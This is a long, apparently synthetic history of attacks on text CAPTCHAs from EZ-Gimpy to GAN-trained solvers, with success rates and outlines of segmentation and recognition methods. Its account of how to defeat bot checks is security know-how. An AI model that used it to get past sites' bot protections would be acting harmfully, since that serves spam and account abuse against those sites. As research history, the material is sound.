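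It is unclear whether research or abuse prompted the change. The new design is consistent with a response to research because it dropped the dictionary, and Chellapilla and colleagues say that using a dictionary makes a test considerably easier to break. But neither Microsoft paper gives Yahoo's reasons, and an operator that wanted a harder test for another reason might well have made the same change. The delay of nearly two years suggests Yahoo did not regard the published attack as an emergency.

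Manber said in the April 2002 *SIAM News* article that account abuse at Yahoo had continued to increase, though he did not know whether the abusers were solving the test or getting around it. At least some seemed to employ people who spent hours a day opening accounts, and von Ahn told Crissey later that year that he knew of bots that passed their challenges to humans. Replacing EZ-Gimpy with a test harder for programs would have done little to stop either practice. If abuse did prompt the change, it was more likely because spammers had their own programs that could read the words, but there is no direct evidence of that.

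## Character strings at Microsoft, Yahoo and Google, 2003 to 2011

When Yahoo gave up dictionary words in August 2004, Microsoft, Mailblocks and Register.com were already using random characters. Eight random characters allow more than a trillion answers, compared with 561 for EZ-Gimpy, and a program can't use the characters it has read to guess the others. Ticketmaster and Google compromised by using pronounceable invented words. Chellapilla and colleagues thought such words might reduce typing errors, but the words also gave programs some of the help that a dictionary would.

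Random strings prevented attackers from working through a list of answers, but did not stop a program that could read the characters one by one.

### The attacks of 2004

Chellapilla and Simard's programs read characters this way. For each test, the Microsoft researchers labelled 2,500 challenges by hand and used 1,600 of them to train a neural network to recognise characters. The segmentation routines were simple, typically turning the image black and white, filtering out thin lines and treating each remaining connected patch of ink as a character.

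| Test | Average length | Images segmented correctly | Characters recognised | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 5 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, from August 2004 | 5 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| EZ-Gimpy | 4.8 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 6.23 | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 6.5 | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.89% |

Most of the spread in success rates comes from segmentation. The program separated the characters about nine times as often at Register.com as at Google. Recognition varied much less. Once the program had separated the characters, it read all of them correctly between 30% and 78% of the time. At Google, a perfect recogniser would have raised the success rate only to 10.2%, while perfect segmentation would have raised it to about 48%. Google's letters were bent and so close together that they often touched,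 though the image had no background clutter or added lines.

This program passed Yahoo's replacement for EZ-Gimpy more often than it passed EZ-Gimpy itself. It had never used the dictionary, so it was not hindered when Yahoo stopped using dictionary words, and it read the new characters more accurately. Yahoo had removed the weakness that helped Moy and colleagues reach 99%, but in the same year this program could pass almost half of the new challenges.

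### People and computers on single characters

Designers could still try to stop such programs by distorting each character more heavily. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) compared a neural network with 44 employees of a large software company. Both were given isolated characters to name, so neither had to find them first.

The group ran seven experiments, each with one kind of distortion or clutter that grew stronger in steps. Two warped the character, and the other five added arcs, curved strokes of various thicknesses. Some arcs had the same colour as the character and could join it to its neighbours, while others had the background colour and cut it into pieces. In each experiment, the group trained the network on 90,000 characters and tested it on 10,000 new ones. People saw ten characters at each setting.

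The network did at least as well as people in all seven experiments. At mild settings both were nearly perfect. When small ripples distorted the strokes, people did poorly at the third and fourth of four levels, while the network still read more than 99.5% of characters at the third and more than 96% at the fourth. Thin arcs across the character produced a similar gap. Thick arcs covered so much of the character that both people and the network failed, though the network's accuracy fell more slowly.

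The comparison favoured the network, which had been trained on thousands of examples of the same distortion in a single typeface. But an attacker can train a program in the same way, and in the 2004 attacks 1,600 labelled challenges had been enough to recognise between 82% and 96% of characters. The group found no setting at which people read characters reliably and the network did not, so a designer who increased the distortion would turn away people before programs.

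Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that the strength of a text CAPTCHA depends essentially on segmentation, which means finding where each character is. This is harder for a program than recognizing the characters, because it must try many positions and reject everything that is not a character. A network can learn the letter K from thousands of examples, but the shapes that are not characters are too varied to sample, so it mistakes some of the clutter for characters. If it reports 20 candidates in an image with eight characters, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight of them.

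### Arcs as false characters at Microsoft

Microsoft built its own test on this principle. It scattered arcs among the characters, in the same colour and often the same thickness, so that a program would mistake the arcs for characters. Chellapilla and Simard reported that Microsoft had deployed the design in MSN Passport, the login system that handled Hotmail registrations.

Chellapilla and colleagues estimated how well the arcs would work by counting the choices an attacker would face. They expected at least one false candidate for each of the eight real characters, which gives 16 candidates and 12,870 ways to choose eight, so a random choice would succeed less often than their limit of one in 10,000. They acknowledged that a program could improve its odds by ruling out overlapping candidates, but they had no results for a program that tried. The estimate also assumed that the attacker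 had no quick way to tell an arc from a letter.

Their evidence that people could solve the test came from a study of 38 people, who read more than 91% of the characters correctly. This does not show that people met the group's 90% target for whole challenges. At 91% per character, a person would pass only 47% of eight-character challenges if errors were independent. Errors probably clustered in a few difficult images, which would make the real pass rate higher.

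### How pixel counts and shape rules separated the characters

*A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), by Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad of Newcastle University, described an attack they had developed in the summer of 2007. They studied 100 challenges from Microsoft's site, each with eight capital letters and digits in dark blue on light grey, and found several quick ways to tell arcs from letters. They then tested their program on another 500 challenges.

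The program turns the image black and white and repairs one-pixel cracks where pale arcs have cut through a letter. It cuts the image wherever a column has no dark pixels, which leaves a few chunks. Within each chunk, it picks a dark pixel and spreads outwards to every dark pixel connected to it, like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. Each connected shape becomes one object, which may be a letter, an arc or several of them joined together.

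A few rules then remove the arcs. An object that encloses a loop, as "A", "B" and "8" do, must contain a character. An object without a loop that has 50 dark pixels or fewer is too small to be a character. Characters are side by side near the middle of the image, so an object directly above or below another is probably an arc. This rule removed the most arcs. If more than eight objects remain, the extra one is usually the first or the last.

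If fewer than eight objects remain, some characters must be touching. Without needing to recognise any letters, the program uses the width of each chunk and the number of objects in it to locate the joined characters, then cuts them into equal parts.

The attack separated all eight characters correctly in 92% of test challenges, taking about 80 milliseconds per challenge on an ordinary desktop computer. It failed when its rules did not identify an arc, when a wide letter such as "W" looked like two letters, or when joined letters had unequal widths.

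The often-quoted overall success rate of about 60% is an estimate, because Yan and El Ahmad did not run a recogniser on the separated characters. They took a recognition rate of 95% from Microsoft's research and calculated 0.92 × 0.95^8, or 61%. They considered this conservative because the characters on Microsoft's site were less distorted than those in the research. Even a recogniser that got only half of the characters right would have passed about 0.36% of challenges, 36 times the designers' limit of 0.01%.

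Some of the weaknesses came from Microsoft's efforts to keep the test readable. In its studies, people did badly when thick arcs crossed the letters but read at least 92% of characters when the arcs didn't touch them. Microsoft therefore kept the thick arcs off the letters, which left gaps that let the Newcastle program treat many arcs as separate objects. Because every string had eight characters, the program could also determine when to stop removing arcs and how many joined letters to look for.

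### The same tools at Yahoo and Google

Yan and El Ahmad adapted the attack to the test of letters and connecting lines that Yahoo used until March 2008. They separated the characters in about 77% of challenges and estimated a success rate of about 60%. Against Google's crowded letters, the paint-bucket step alone separated the characters in 12 of 100 challenges, for an estimated success rate of 8.7%. The step worked only where Google had left gaps between all the letters, and Google appeared to have fixed this before the final version of the paper went to press.

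Yahoo replaced its test in March 2008 with one that also pushed the characters together, and by 10 April Yan and El Ahmad had announced that they had broken it. Varying the number of characters should have made them harder to separate, but a program could often estimate the number from the width of the text. Yan and El Ahmad separated the characters in 33.4% of challenges and estimated a success rate of 25.9%.

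They still considered crowding the most promising defence, if designers applied it properly. But people also had trouble finding the boundaries between crowded characters, because "cl" can look like "d" and "rn" like "m". Yan and El Ahmad found such ambiguities in 6% of Google's challenges in 2007 and about 10% of Yahoo's new ones.

The date an attack was published isn't always the date the test was first broken or the date it was retired. The Newcastle pair told Microsoft about their working segmentation attack in September 2007 and, at its request, kept the paper confidential until 10 April 2008, about seven months later. Yahoo kept its August 2004 test for about three and a half years, although an attack on it was published within months.

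### The spam attacks of early 2008

While that paper was still confidential, reports appeared that spammers were getting past all three companies' tests. Some of these reports had much stronger evidence than others.

In January 2008, a Russian security team claimed to have written a program that broke Yahoo's CAPTCHA about 35% of the time. The team published no technical details, so outsiders could not check the figure. The claim was also not evidence that spammers were using such a program.

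The Hotmail report described real abuse. In early February observers noticed a surge of spam from Windows Live accounts, and the security firm Websense analysed a bot that was opening them. The bot sent each image to a remote server for an answer and passed about 30% to 35% of challenges. Yan and El Ahmad pointed out that nobody outside the operation could tell whether the server ran a program or passed the images to low-paid workers.

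Websense also reported on bots at Gmail, and its report is the source of the estimate that one attempt in five succeeded. A passage quoted in Coding Horror's *CAPTCHA is Dead, Long Live CAPTCHA!* (2008) attributes the 20% to two algorithms used by the bot, which implies that software solved the CAPTCHAs. But the Virus Bulletin writer doubted that bots alone could reach such success rates and suspected that people were helping them. He thought Websense's Gmail report seemed to confirm this.

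The low success rates are some evidence that software, rather than people, solved the CAPTCHAs, since people paid to read these images should pass more than a third of them. But paid workers may be careless or answer too late, so the low rates don't rule them out.

The Newcastle results are better evidence of what software could do at the time. A simple program could probably have passed more than half of the challenges at Hotmail and Yahoo, so automated solving is plausible at both. The evidence is weaker for Gmail, where the estimated success rate of 8.7% was less than half of the reported 20%. Spammers may have had a better program than the researchers, but nobody published one. Automated solving was therefore likely at Hotmail, possible at Gmail and unconfirmed at Yahoo.

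Jeff Atwood, the programmer who writes Coding Horror, called the Google, Hotmail and Yahoo tests "unbreakable" in November 2007. The following year he conceded that he was "0 for 3". His claim was already out of date when he made it. Microsoft had known for two months about the Newcastle attack, which Atwood could not have known about. But earlier results were available to him. Chellapilla and Simard had passed 45.7% of challenges on what appears to be the same Yahoo design, and 4.89% on an earlier version of Google's. According to Coding Horror, even a 5% success rate against an email service is a cause for serious concern.

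PWNtcha, a website that catalogued weak CAPTCHAs, made the same mistake. According to Yan and El Ahmad, it still rated the Microsoft and Yahoo tests "very good" in January 2008.

### Decaptcha

The attacks so far had each targeted a few tests. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell, at Stanford University, built a single tool, Decaptcha, and tried it on 15 tests from popular websites. It works in five stages:

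1. Pre-processing removes the background and turns the image black and white.
2. Segmentation separates the characters. The default method is the paint-bucket technique from the Newcastle attack.
3. Post-segmentation cleans up each piece and scales it to a standard size.
4. Recognition names the character in each piece.
5. Post-processing corrects the whole answer where possible, for example with a spelling checker if the test uses real words.

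The table gives the results on 1,000 new challenges from each site. Bursztein and colleagues report coverage, which they call recall, and precision. The success rate is the product of the two.

| Site | Main defence | Coverage | Precision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaupload | Crowded letters | not available | 93% | not available |
| Captcha.net | Background | 96% | 73% | 70% |
| NIH | Background | 87% | 72% | 63% |
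| Blizzard | Background | 75% | 70% | 53% |
| Authorize | Background | 84% | 66% | 55% |
| eBay | Crowded letters | 95% | 43% | 41% |
| Reddit | Background | 71% | 42% | 30% |
| Slashdot | Lines | 52% | 35% | 18% |
| Wikipedia | not available | 57% | 25% | 14% |
| Digg | Lines | 86% | 20% | 17% |
| CNN | Lines | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| Baidu | Crowded letters | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Skyrock | Background | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
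| Google | Crowded letters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA | Crowded letters | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The main result, 13 of 15 tests broken, uses the team's threshold of 1% precision. If success is measured over all challenges instead, Skyrock falls below 1% and the count drops to 12. Those 12 are well above 1% on either measure.

Bursztein and colleagues tried two standard recognition methods and got very similar results. They found that recognition was never the bottleneck, which agrees with the Microsoft experiments of 2005. After Decaptcha had trained on only 100 labelled challenges, its results showed whether it could break a test.

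Crowding the letters together produced both the attacker's best and worst results, so how carefully a site applied a defence mattered more than which one it chose. eBay crowded its characters but always used six digits of roughly equal width, so Decaptcha could guess where to cut without finding the boundaries. Baidu always used four characters, which was enough for Decaptcha to reach a precision of 5% despite heavy tilting and added lines. Slashdot used dictionary words, and the spelling checker raised precision from 24% to 35%. Designers had known since EZ-Gimpy that dictionary words were risky, and the Newcastle paper had shown three years earlier how a fixed length helps an attacker.

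Decaptcha also took less work to adapt to a new test than the earlier programs did. It took at least a year to develop, but it broke seven of the tests without any new algorithm, and the last three, CNN, Megaupload and Reddit, took less than three hours in all. A person still had to choose and adjust the methods for each test, so it was not fully generic.

Google and reCAPTCHA resisted attack because they crowded letters of unpredictable width into strings of unpredictable length, which left no regular pattern to show where to separate the letters. Bursztein and colleagues wrote that Google's scheme remained unbroken after more than four years in use. That cannot be true of every version, because the Newcastle program had separated the letters in 12 of 100 Google challenges before Google closed the gaps between them.

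This resistance may have made reCAPTCHA harder for people too. Bursztein and colleagues at Stanford cite earlier measurements in which people solved 72% to 75% of its challenges, even on an optimistic count, compared with 89% to 98% at Authorize, Baidu, Blizzard and eBay. They thought attackers could beat tests without a usable pattern only by recognising the letters without separating them first, which later solvers did.

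## reCAPTCHA's scanned words

Most text CAPTCHAs showed characters that a computer had drawn and distorted. reCAPTCHA, which von Ahn and others at Carnegie Mellon launched in 2007, took its words from old books and newspapers. Libraries and companies were scanning such material and converting it to text with OCR software, which failed on about 20% of the words in older, faded print. reCAPTCHA showed those words to people who had to solve a CAPTCHA anyway. In its first year, visitors solved more than 1.2 billion challenges and deciphered over 440 million words, according to *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, *Science*, 2008).

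### One known word and one unknown

Each challenge showed two words in random order. The service had the answer to one of them, the control word, and checked only that one. If a visitor typed it correctly, the service let the visitor through and recorded the other answer as a guess at the unknown word.

To choose the words, the service had two OCR programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or if it was not in an English dictionary, the service showed it to visitors as an unknown word. Each visitor's answer counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to enter the digitized text. A word became a control word only if the first three visitors agreed on a reading that neither program had given, so control words were ones that both programs had misread. The service distorted every word again before showing it, for example by drawing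 a line through it.

The designers expected these words to be harder for programs than ordinary distorted text. Computer-generated distortions come from a limited set of transformations, which a program can learn from enough examples. Old print fades in ways that are harder to model, and scanning adds more noise. Von Ahn and colleagues tried the algorithms from three earlier attacks, including those of Mori and Malik and of Chellapilla and Simard, and none solved any reCAPTCHA challenges.

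That result is weaker than it sounds, because the attackers had designed those programs for other tests. Chellapilla and Simard had needed a new segmentation routine for every scheme. The failure of two general-purpose OCR programs also doesn't mean that a third program will fail, because an attacker can write one for this task alone.

The design also made it possible to estimate how useful a break would be. Control words made up about 4% of the words in the scanned books, so a program that read all of them would raise OCR accuracy on those books by about 4 percentage points, and one that read 5% of them would raise it by about 0.2 points.

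Only the control word protected the site, because the service didn't know the correct answer for the other word. A program that read each word correctly half the time would have passed 50% of challenges, rather than the 25% it would have passed if both words had counted. Blind guessing still had almost no chance of working, because the service had more than 100,000 control words and showed common and rare ones equally often.

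The unknown word created another risk. If enough visitors gave the same false answer, it could become the accepted answer to a future control word. Von Ahn and colleagues considered this infeasible because a program guessing at random would have a one in 10^15 chance of getting the required three different control words right. But that calculation doesn't cover an attacker who can read some of the words. A program that passes 5% of the time would get three control words right once in 8,000 attempts, and people would usually get all three right. Baecher and colleagues warned that such an attack remains possible when a challenge contains only a few known words, even if visitors can't tell which ones.

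People solved the early version 96.1% of the time, over more than a billion responses. A sample of 1,000 users took 13.1 seconds on average, about as long as another 1,000 took to read seven random characters. The Stanford team cited a much lower success rate in 2011, 72% to 75%. The figures may refer to different versions of the images, and they may also count different things, since the service could check only one of the two words.

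### Breaks of a changing test

Google bought reCAPTCHA in September 2009 (Fleishman, 2009, *Google Acquires CAPTCHA Service*). Because the service ran centrally and its images kept changing, Baecher and colleagues advised readers to be sceptical of claims that someone had broken it. Such a claim could refer only to one version at one time, and outsiders could rarely check it without a large set of images from the same period. By the time anyone checked, a quick change to the service might also have made the attack useless.

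In December 2009, Jonathan Wilkins published an attack he had developed against reCAPTCHA's images from early 2008. His program thinned and thickened the strokes to remove the line through each word, then passed the result to ordinary OCR software. In a test of 200 challenges, it read both words correctly in 5% of them and only one word in another 25%.

Since the site checked only the control word, the program's true success rate on these images was between 5% and 30%. Wilkins assumed that when his program read only one word, it was the control word half the time, which gave him an optimistic estimate of 17.5%. Baecher and colleagues doubted this assumption, and it may have been too generous. The service chose control words that two OCR programs had both misread, whereas one of those programs might have read the unknown word correctly. When a program based on OCR got only one word right,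 it was therefore probably more often the unknown one.

Baecher and colleagues took 5% as the highest attack success rate reCAPTCHA's designers would tolerate, but the designers' footnote says that a scheme is broken at "even 5%" and gives one in 10,000 as the usual limit. The small sample leaves the attack's exact success rate uncertain, but it is still far above one in 10,000.

Google replied that Wilkins had tested an old version of reCAPTCHA that it had since changed. This was true of his main result, but he had also tested a newer version. Ordinary OCR software, with no preparation of the image, passed about 5% of the newer version's challenges and none of the older version's. Baecher and colleagues saw this as some indication that the change had weakened the test.

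Soon after Wilkins published his attack, reCAPTCHA began reversing the colours inside an ellipse placed at random over the words. Baecher and colleagues thought this was a response, though their only evidence was the timing. They doubted it would help much, because the ellipse had a smooth outline and formed a large dark patch, so a program might find and remove it. The earlier attacks should then work again. They expected reCAPTCHA to need another change before long.

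In August 2010 Chad Houck, an independent researcher, presented a new attack on reCAPTCHA at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The conference abstract, *Decoding reCAPTCHA* (2010), gives a "very conservative" success rate of 10%. Houck had published a paper before the event, and Dark Reading's *Researcher Cracks ReCAPTCHA* (2010) reports his claim that Google then made changes that defeated several of his algorithms. He quickly developed others, and the article puts his success rate on the updated version at 30%.

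Some attacks were easier to adapt when the images changed. Schneier's *New Attacks on CAPTCHAs* reproduces an abstract describing one that worked on both reCAPTCHA and Google's own text test. While the researchers were working on the attack, reCAPTCHA introduced a defence they had not known about, and they got past it with a minor adjustment. They concluded that their attack exploited something basic about tests that crowd letters together, rather than a flaw in a single version.

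Decaptcha, the Stanford tool, solved none of the reCAPTCHA challenges in its 2011 test. This result shows only that one program could not read one version, so Baecher and colleagues' warning applies to failures too. The changes to reCAPTCHA still had practical value, because a spammer whose program stopped working had to rewrite it.

### Reading the whole string at once

Google's researchers were meanwhile trying to read the house numbers in Street View, the part of Google Maps that shows photographs of streets. Its images contain millions of these numbers, which can help match buildings to addresses. According to SlashGear's *Street View And reCAPTCHA Teams Create Puzzle-Solving Algorithm*, Google began putting some of them into reCAPTCHA challenges around 2012 and used visitors' answers to improve its maps. In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google described a program that could read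 the numbers itself, and they also tested it on reCAPTCHA's distorted text.

Earlier programs usually found the number in a photograph, cut it into digits and identified each digit separately. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced all three steps with one convolutional neural network, a program that passes small filters across an image. The filters in its first layer detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers detect combinations of them. The network is called deep because it has many layers, and the best one for house numbers had eleven between the image and the answer.

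The network has several outputs, all based on the same information about the image. One estimates the number of characters, and the others estimate the character in each position. To score a possible answer, the program multiplies the probability of its length by the probability of each of its characters. Suppose the network gives a 98% probability that a number has three digits, and probabilities of 99%, 97% and 99% that they are 4, 1 and 7. The answer "417" then scores 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 93%. If the best answer scores too low, the program can leave the image to a person.

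The researchers needed only images and the correct strings to train the network. Nobody had to mark the boundaries between characters, and the program never had to split the image into separate characters. The network still had to work out which marks belonged to which character, but it learned to do this while learning to recognize the characters.

This removed the main protection of crowded text, which had defeated Decaptcha by leaving it no reliable places to cut.

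The network read more than 96% of complete numbers correctly in a public collection of house numbers, and it reached 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text.

The reCAPTCHA figure comes from synthetic images of computer-generated distorted text. It therefore doesn't show how well the network would have read faded words from old books, which the designers had considered the most important source of difficulty. But some of reCAPTCHA's control words, the part of the challenge that protected the site, were also computer-generated rather than scanned, and the figure is directly relevant to those.

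Google also had an advantage over outside attackers because it owned the service and could produce as many training images with known answers as it needed. The Stanford team, for example, had to pay people to label the challenges it collected. An attacker who copied Google's method in 2013 might have had a much lower success rate, at least at first.

Von Ahn and colleagues had predicted that a program able to read reCAPTCHA would advance OCR. With Google's network, the advance in OCR came first, since Google built it to read house numbers and it turned out to read CAPTCHAs too. Wilkins's attack fits the prediction less well because it relied mostly on existing software.

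### Why Google kept a test it could solve

Google announced the result on 16 April 2014 in a blog post, *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter*. One reader commented that they succeeded about 90% of the time, so they might be less likely to pass than the computer.

Vinay Shet, reCAPTCHA's product manager, said that "relying on distorted text alone isn't enough" (New Atlas). But he said a program's ability to read the text "doesn't mean that reCAPTCHA itself is broken or ineffective" (Digital Trends, *Google cracks CAPTCHA with an algorithm that's 99.8 percent accurate*). Over the previous year, Google had added risk scoring, which judged what visitors did before, during and after they typed the answer, so a program could read the words correctly and still look suspicious.

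Both statements can be true if "reCAPTCHA" means the whole service rather than just the words. Google's program had broken the text by any of the proposed standards. Outsiders could not easily check whether the rest of the service still kept bots out, because laboratory tests on stored images do not involve the risk scoring.

By then, Google was using an easier text test for visitors who were unlikely to be attackers, for instance because they came from a trusted network address. *Easy Does It* (Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues, 2014) describes the test, which Google's researchers designed mainly to get the visitor to interact with the page. Google served it to millions of users, who passed it 95.3% of the time, a 6.7% improvement on its previous design. The researchers said this did not weaken Google's security, because its system did not rely on CAPTCHAs alone.

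Making the text harder would not have restored the old protection. Bursztein and colleagues tested more than 27,000 paid participants and found that people could still read letters that just touched, but their accuracy fell sharply once letters overlapped. Repeated challenges would not have helped either, since they work only while people do better than programs.

The words could still stop weaker programs. Google had published its method but not a finished solver, and building one took training images, computing power and some skill. Many spammers may have found that too expensive just to create accounts or post comments. A site needs a CAPTCHA to stop the programs that visit it, which may be years behind the best laboratory programs.

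In December 2014 Google introduced a version of reCAPTCHA that asked most visitors only to tick a box and showed picture grids to those Google suspected of being bots. Websites had to change their code to use it, and sites that didn't kept showing the distorted words. The words stayed in use for years after Google had solved them, until it shut down the text version.

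## Solvers that work on many text schemes

Designers could once defeat most solvers by changing the test. Even Decaptcha needed a person to adapt it to each new scheme, and Google's network learned from training images that only Google could produce in unlimited numbers. Outsiders needed a way to attack a new scheme without more expert work or millions of labelled images.

### Trying every plausible cut

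In *The End is Nigh* (2014), Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues at Google and Stanford described a solver that locates and reads characters at the same time. Chellapilla and Simard had suggested combining the two steps almost ten years earlier.

The program traces the top and bottom outlines of the text and marks the points where each outline starts to curve the other way. A line from a point on the top to a point on the bottom is a possible cut, and there are far more possible cuts than characters. Any two cuts enclose a piece of the image. The program keeps the pieces that are about as wide as a character, compares each with labelled examples and scores the match. A chain of pieces from one end of the text to the other spells out a possible answer and counts as a vote for it, weighted by the chain's scores. A bad cut does less harm than it did in earlier solvers, because the pieces on either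 side of it match poorly and the chain gets less weight than a better one.

Trying so many cuts was slow, and early versions took up to nine hours on a 12-letter challenge. Discarding cuts that slanted too far or ran through too much ink reduced the time on Baidu's test from 246 seconds to 3.9, while the success rate fell from 21% to 17%. With further shortcuts, the program averaged about six seconds per challenge on a laptop.

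For each scheme, Bursztein and colleagues gave the program 26 labelled examples of each character, and collecting them took well under 1,000 challenges. The program then showed a person each piece it had misread that lay between two pieces it had read correctly. The person judged whether the program had cut the piece out wrongly or only misread it, and correctly cut pieces became new examples. One round raised the success rate on Baidu's 2011 test from 17% to 39%, though the average gain across schemes was only 6.7 percentage points.

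The team tested eight designs from six services without changing any settings between them. The success rate ranged from 5.3% on Yahoo to 55.2% on a new Baidu test with hollow letters. Baidu had introduced that test after 2011, and it was easier for the program than the old one. On reCAPTCHA's 2011 words, the program solved 22.7% of challenges, compared with 40.4% for an attack that other researchers had built for that test. The paper's abstract gives 33.3% for reCAPTCHA, which does not match its detailed results. The program also solved 51% of CNN's challenges, which the specialised attack could not solve.

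Crowding the letters further would have stopped the program only by making the tests too hard for people. Bursztein and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers 16,000 challenges with different letter spacings and ran the program on the same spacings. When the letters overlapped enough to bring the program's success rate close to zero, people solved fewer than 20% of the challenges.

The method's designers thought that reproducing it would cost a spammer more than hiring people to solve the challenges.

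### Putting fragments back together

Gao, Yan and colleagues simplified the attack in *A Simple Generic Attack on Text Captchas* (2016). In a 2008 paper with El Ahmad, Jeff Yan had doubted that one segmentation attack could work on every text CAPTCHA, because hundreds of designs were in use. He expected researchers to assemble a toolbox of separate methods instead.

The new program breaks the text into fragments smaller than characters and then works out which ones belong together. It uses four Log-Gabor filters, a signal-processing technique, each of which picks out strokes running in one direction (horizontal, vertical or diagonal). The program numbers the fragments from left to right and lists every run of neighbouring fragments that has a plausible width for a character. It compares each run with labelled examples, gives the run's best reading a confidence score, and finds the chain of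 readings with the highest total score.

In one Baidu challenge, the filters produced 14 fragments. The program read fragments 1 to 3 as "s" with a confidence of 0.81, 4 to 7 as "d" (0.87), 8 to 10 as "n" (0.80) and 11 to 14 as "3" (0.84), for a total of 3.32. Reading fragments 4 to 6 as "c" instead would have led to "sck3", which totals only 2.58, so the program answered "sdn3".

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on ten schemes used by the 20 most popular websites, with 500 challenges from each for training and 500 for testing. It passed between 5.0% and 77.2% of the test challenges, depending on the scheme, in 3 to 29 seconds on a cheap desktop computer. The filter settings were the same for every scheme, and a person only had to measure each scheme's narrowest and widest characters. The attack also passed 7.8% of challenges on an old version of reCAPTCHA on which Decaptcha had scored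 zero.

The team tried some defences. Moving Baidu's letters three pixels closer together cut the success rate from 44.2% to 8.4%, and bending the whole string on Amazon's test cut it from 25.8% to 5.4%. Both changes help a site that limits attempts, but the reduced success rates are still well above the 1% threshold.

When Gao and colleagues used a convolutional network to recognise the characters instead of comparing them with stored examples, the success rate fell on eight of the ten schemes. On reCAPTCHA it fell from 77.2% to 38.4%. This was probably because 500 challenges were too few to train the network.

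### Learning letters instead of schemes

*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* explains that researchers at Vicarious, an AI company in San Francisco, chose text CAPTCHAs to test their model of vision because people can read a new typeface without seeing 500 examples of it.

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) describes the model, a Recursive Cortical Network. It builds a letter from short pieces of edge, which join into longer contours and then into a whole shape. Links between neighbouring pieces let each one shift a little while keeping the outline connected, so the model still recognises a bent "A". It also treats a letter as separate from its background, so it can learn letters one at a time and later interpret an image in which several overlap. The designers built these assumptions about shapes into the model, whereas most neural networks have to learn them from data.

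The model passed 66.6% of challenges on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo and 57.1% on PayPal. When Vicarious adjusted it to a single style, it reached up to 90%. According to Inside Science, people passed 87.4% on reCAPTCHA. HotHardware's *AI Inspired By Human Visual Cortex Demolishes Annoying CAPTCHA Prompts* reports that the model needed five training examples per character for its reCAPTCHA result, and that comparable neural networks needed 50,000 times as many. George's *A generative model for vision* also reports a smaller saving, a factor of 300, from a test on text in ordinary photographs, not on CAPTCHAs.

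Vicarious announced in a 2013 video that it could solve CAPTCHAs, but it published the details only in October 2017. Gao and colleagues complained that in the meantime nobody could judge whether the claim was valid. Dating the break by the announcement instead of the published method would put it four years earlier.

The model needed far fewer training examples, but designing it took unusual expertise. Later attackers mostly used ordinary neural networks, which are easy to obtain, and made up for the shortage of real challenges by training on imitation ones.

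### Training on imitation challenges

To train a network on imitations, an attacker starts with a program that draws images in the style of the target scheme. The program chooses each string, so every image comes with the right answer, and it can produce as many images as the network needs. The network will still make mistakes where the imitations differ from the real challenges, but a few hundred real images with hand-typed answers can correct many of them.

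For *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017), Le, Baydin and colleagues wrote programs that drew CAPTCHAs in seven styles, with settings for the characters, fonts, spacing, distortion and noise. Networks trained on the output solved between 91.0% and 99.9% of new challenges from the same programs, but practically none of the 500 real challenges collected from Wikipedia and 500 from Facebook.

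Tiny differences caused such failures. The network for Wikipedia's style solved 93.6% of imitation challenges, but only 65.2% after a one-pixel change in letter spacing and 24.0% after the addition of noise that people would hardly notice. To prevent this, Le and colleagues made the imitations vary more than the real images do, so that the network could not rely on such details. With a more flexible drawing program, they solved 81% of real Wikipedia challenges and 42% of Facebook's without training on any real images.

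The first result is also a reason to be careful with high success rates from synthetic tests. A network that reads 99% of the images from one drawing program may be useless against the website the program imitates.

In *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018) automated much of the imitation and added the correction with real images. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from real challenges. A person supplies 500 real challenges and specifies which features the scheme uses, such as crossing lines or overlapping letters. Training continues until the second network detects fewer than 5% of the imitations.

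The same generator can draw a string with and without its background and crossing lines. Another network learns from 20,000 such pairs how to clean up an image, fill in hollow letters and widen the gaps between characters. The solver trains on 200,000 cleaned imitations. Finally, the attacker retrains the solver's later, more specialised layers on the 500 real challenges and leaves the early layers, which detect general patterns, unchanged.

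Ye and colleagues tested this on 11 schemes then in use at 32 of the 50 most popular websites, with 1,000 real test challenges for each. The final step made a large difference to some of them:

| Scheme | Imitations only | After 500 real challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Sohu | 83% | 92% |
| eBay | 52% | 86.6% |
| Wikipedia | 7% | 78% |
| Microsoft | 36.6% | 69.6% |
| Weibo | 4.7% | 44% |
| Baidu | 6% | 34% |
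| Google | 0% | 3% |

Google's test held up best because the generator imitated its changing fonts and heavy distortion poorly. The solver's 3% success rate still broke the test by the 1% threshold, but it would have been of little use to an attacker with few network addresses.

The other figures may be somewhat high. Three people labelled each challenge, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest. The solver also worked only on strings of known length. In a preliminary test, another network predicted the length correctly for 89% of Wikipedia challenges. If the 78% success rate assumes a known length, an attack that also had to predict the length would succeed closer to 69% of the time.

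In a study with 20 participants, people did better than the solver on the hardest challenges, which combined overlapping, wavy and distorted letters. People passed 69% of these and the solver passed 40%. The solver did better on letters with a complex background and mild distortion, passing 96% against 91% for people. To take advantage of the gap on the hardest challenges, a site would have had to give visitors a test that they failed almost a third of the time.

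The sensitivity that Le and colleagues found suggests that sites could also add faint patterns that mislead a network but not a person. Ye and colleagues doubted that this defence would last. To design such a pattern, a site needs to know how the attacker's solver behaves, and the attacker can retrain or change the solver once the pattern appears.

### Reading schemes absent from training

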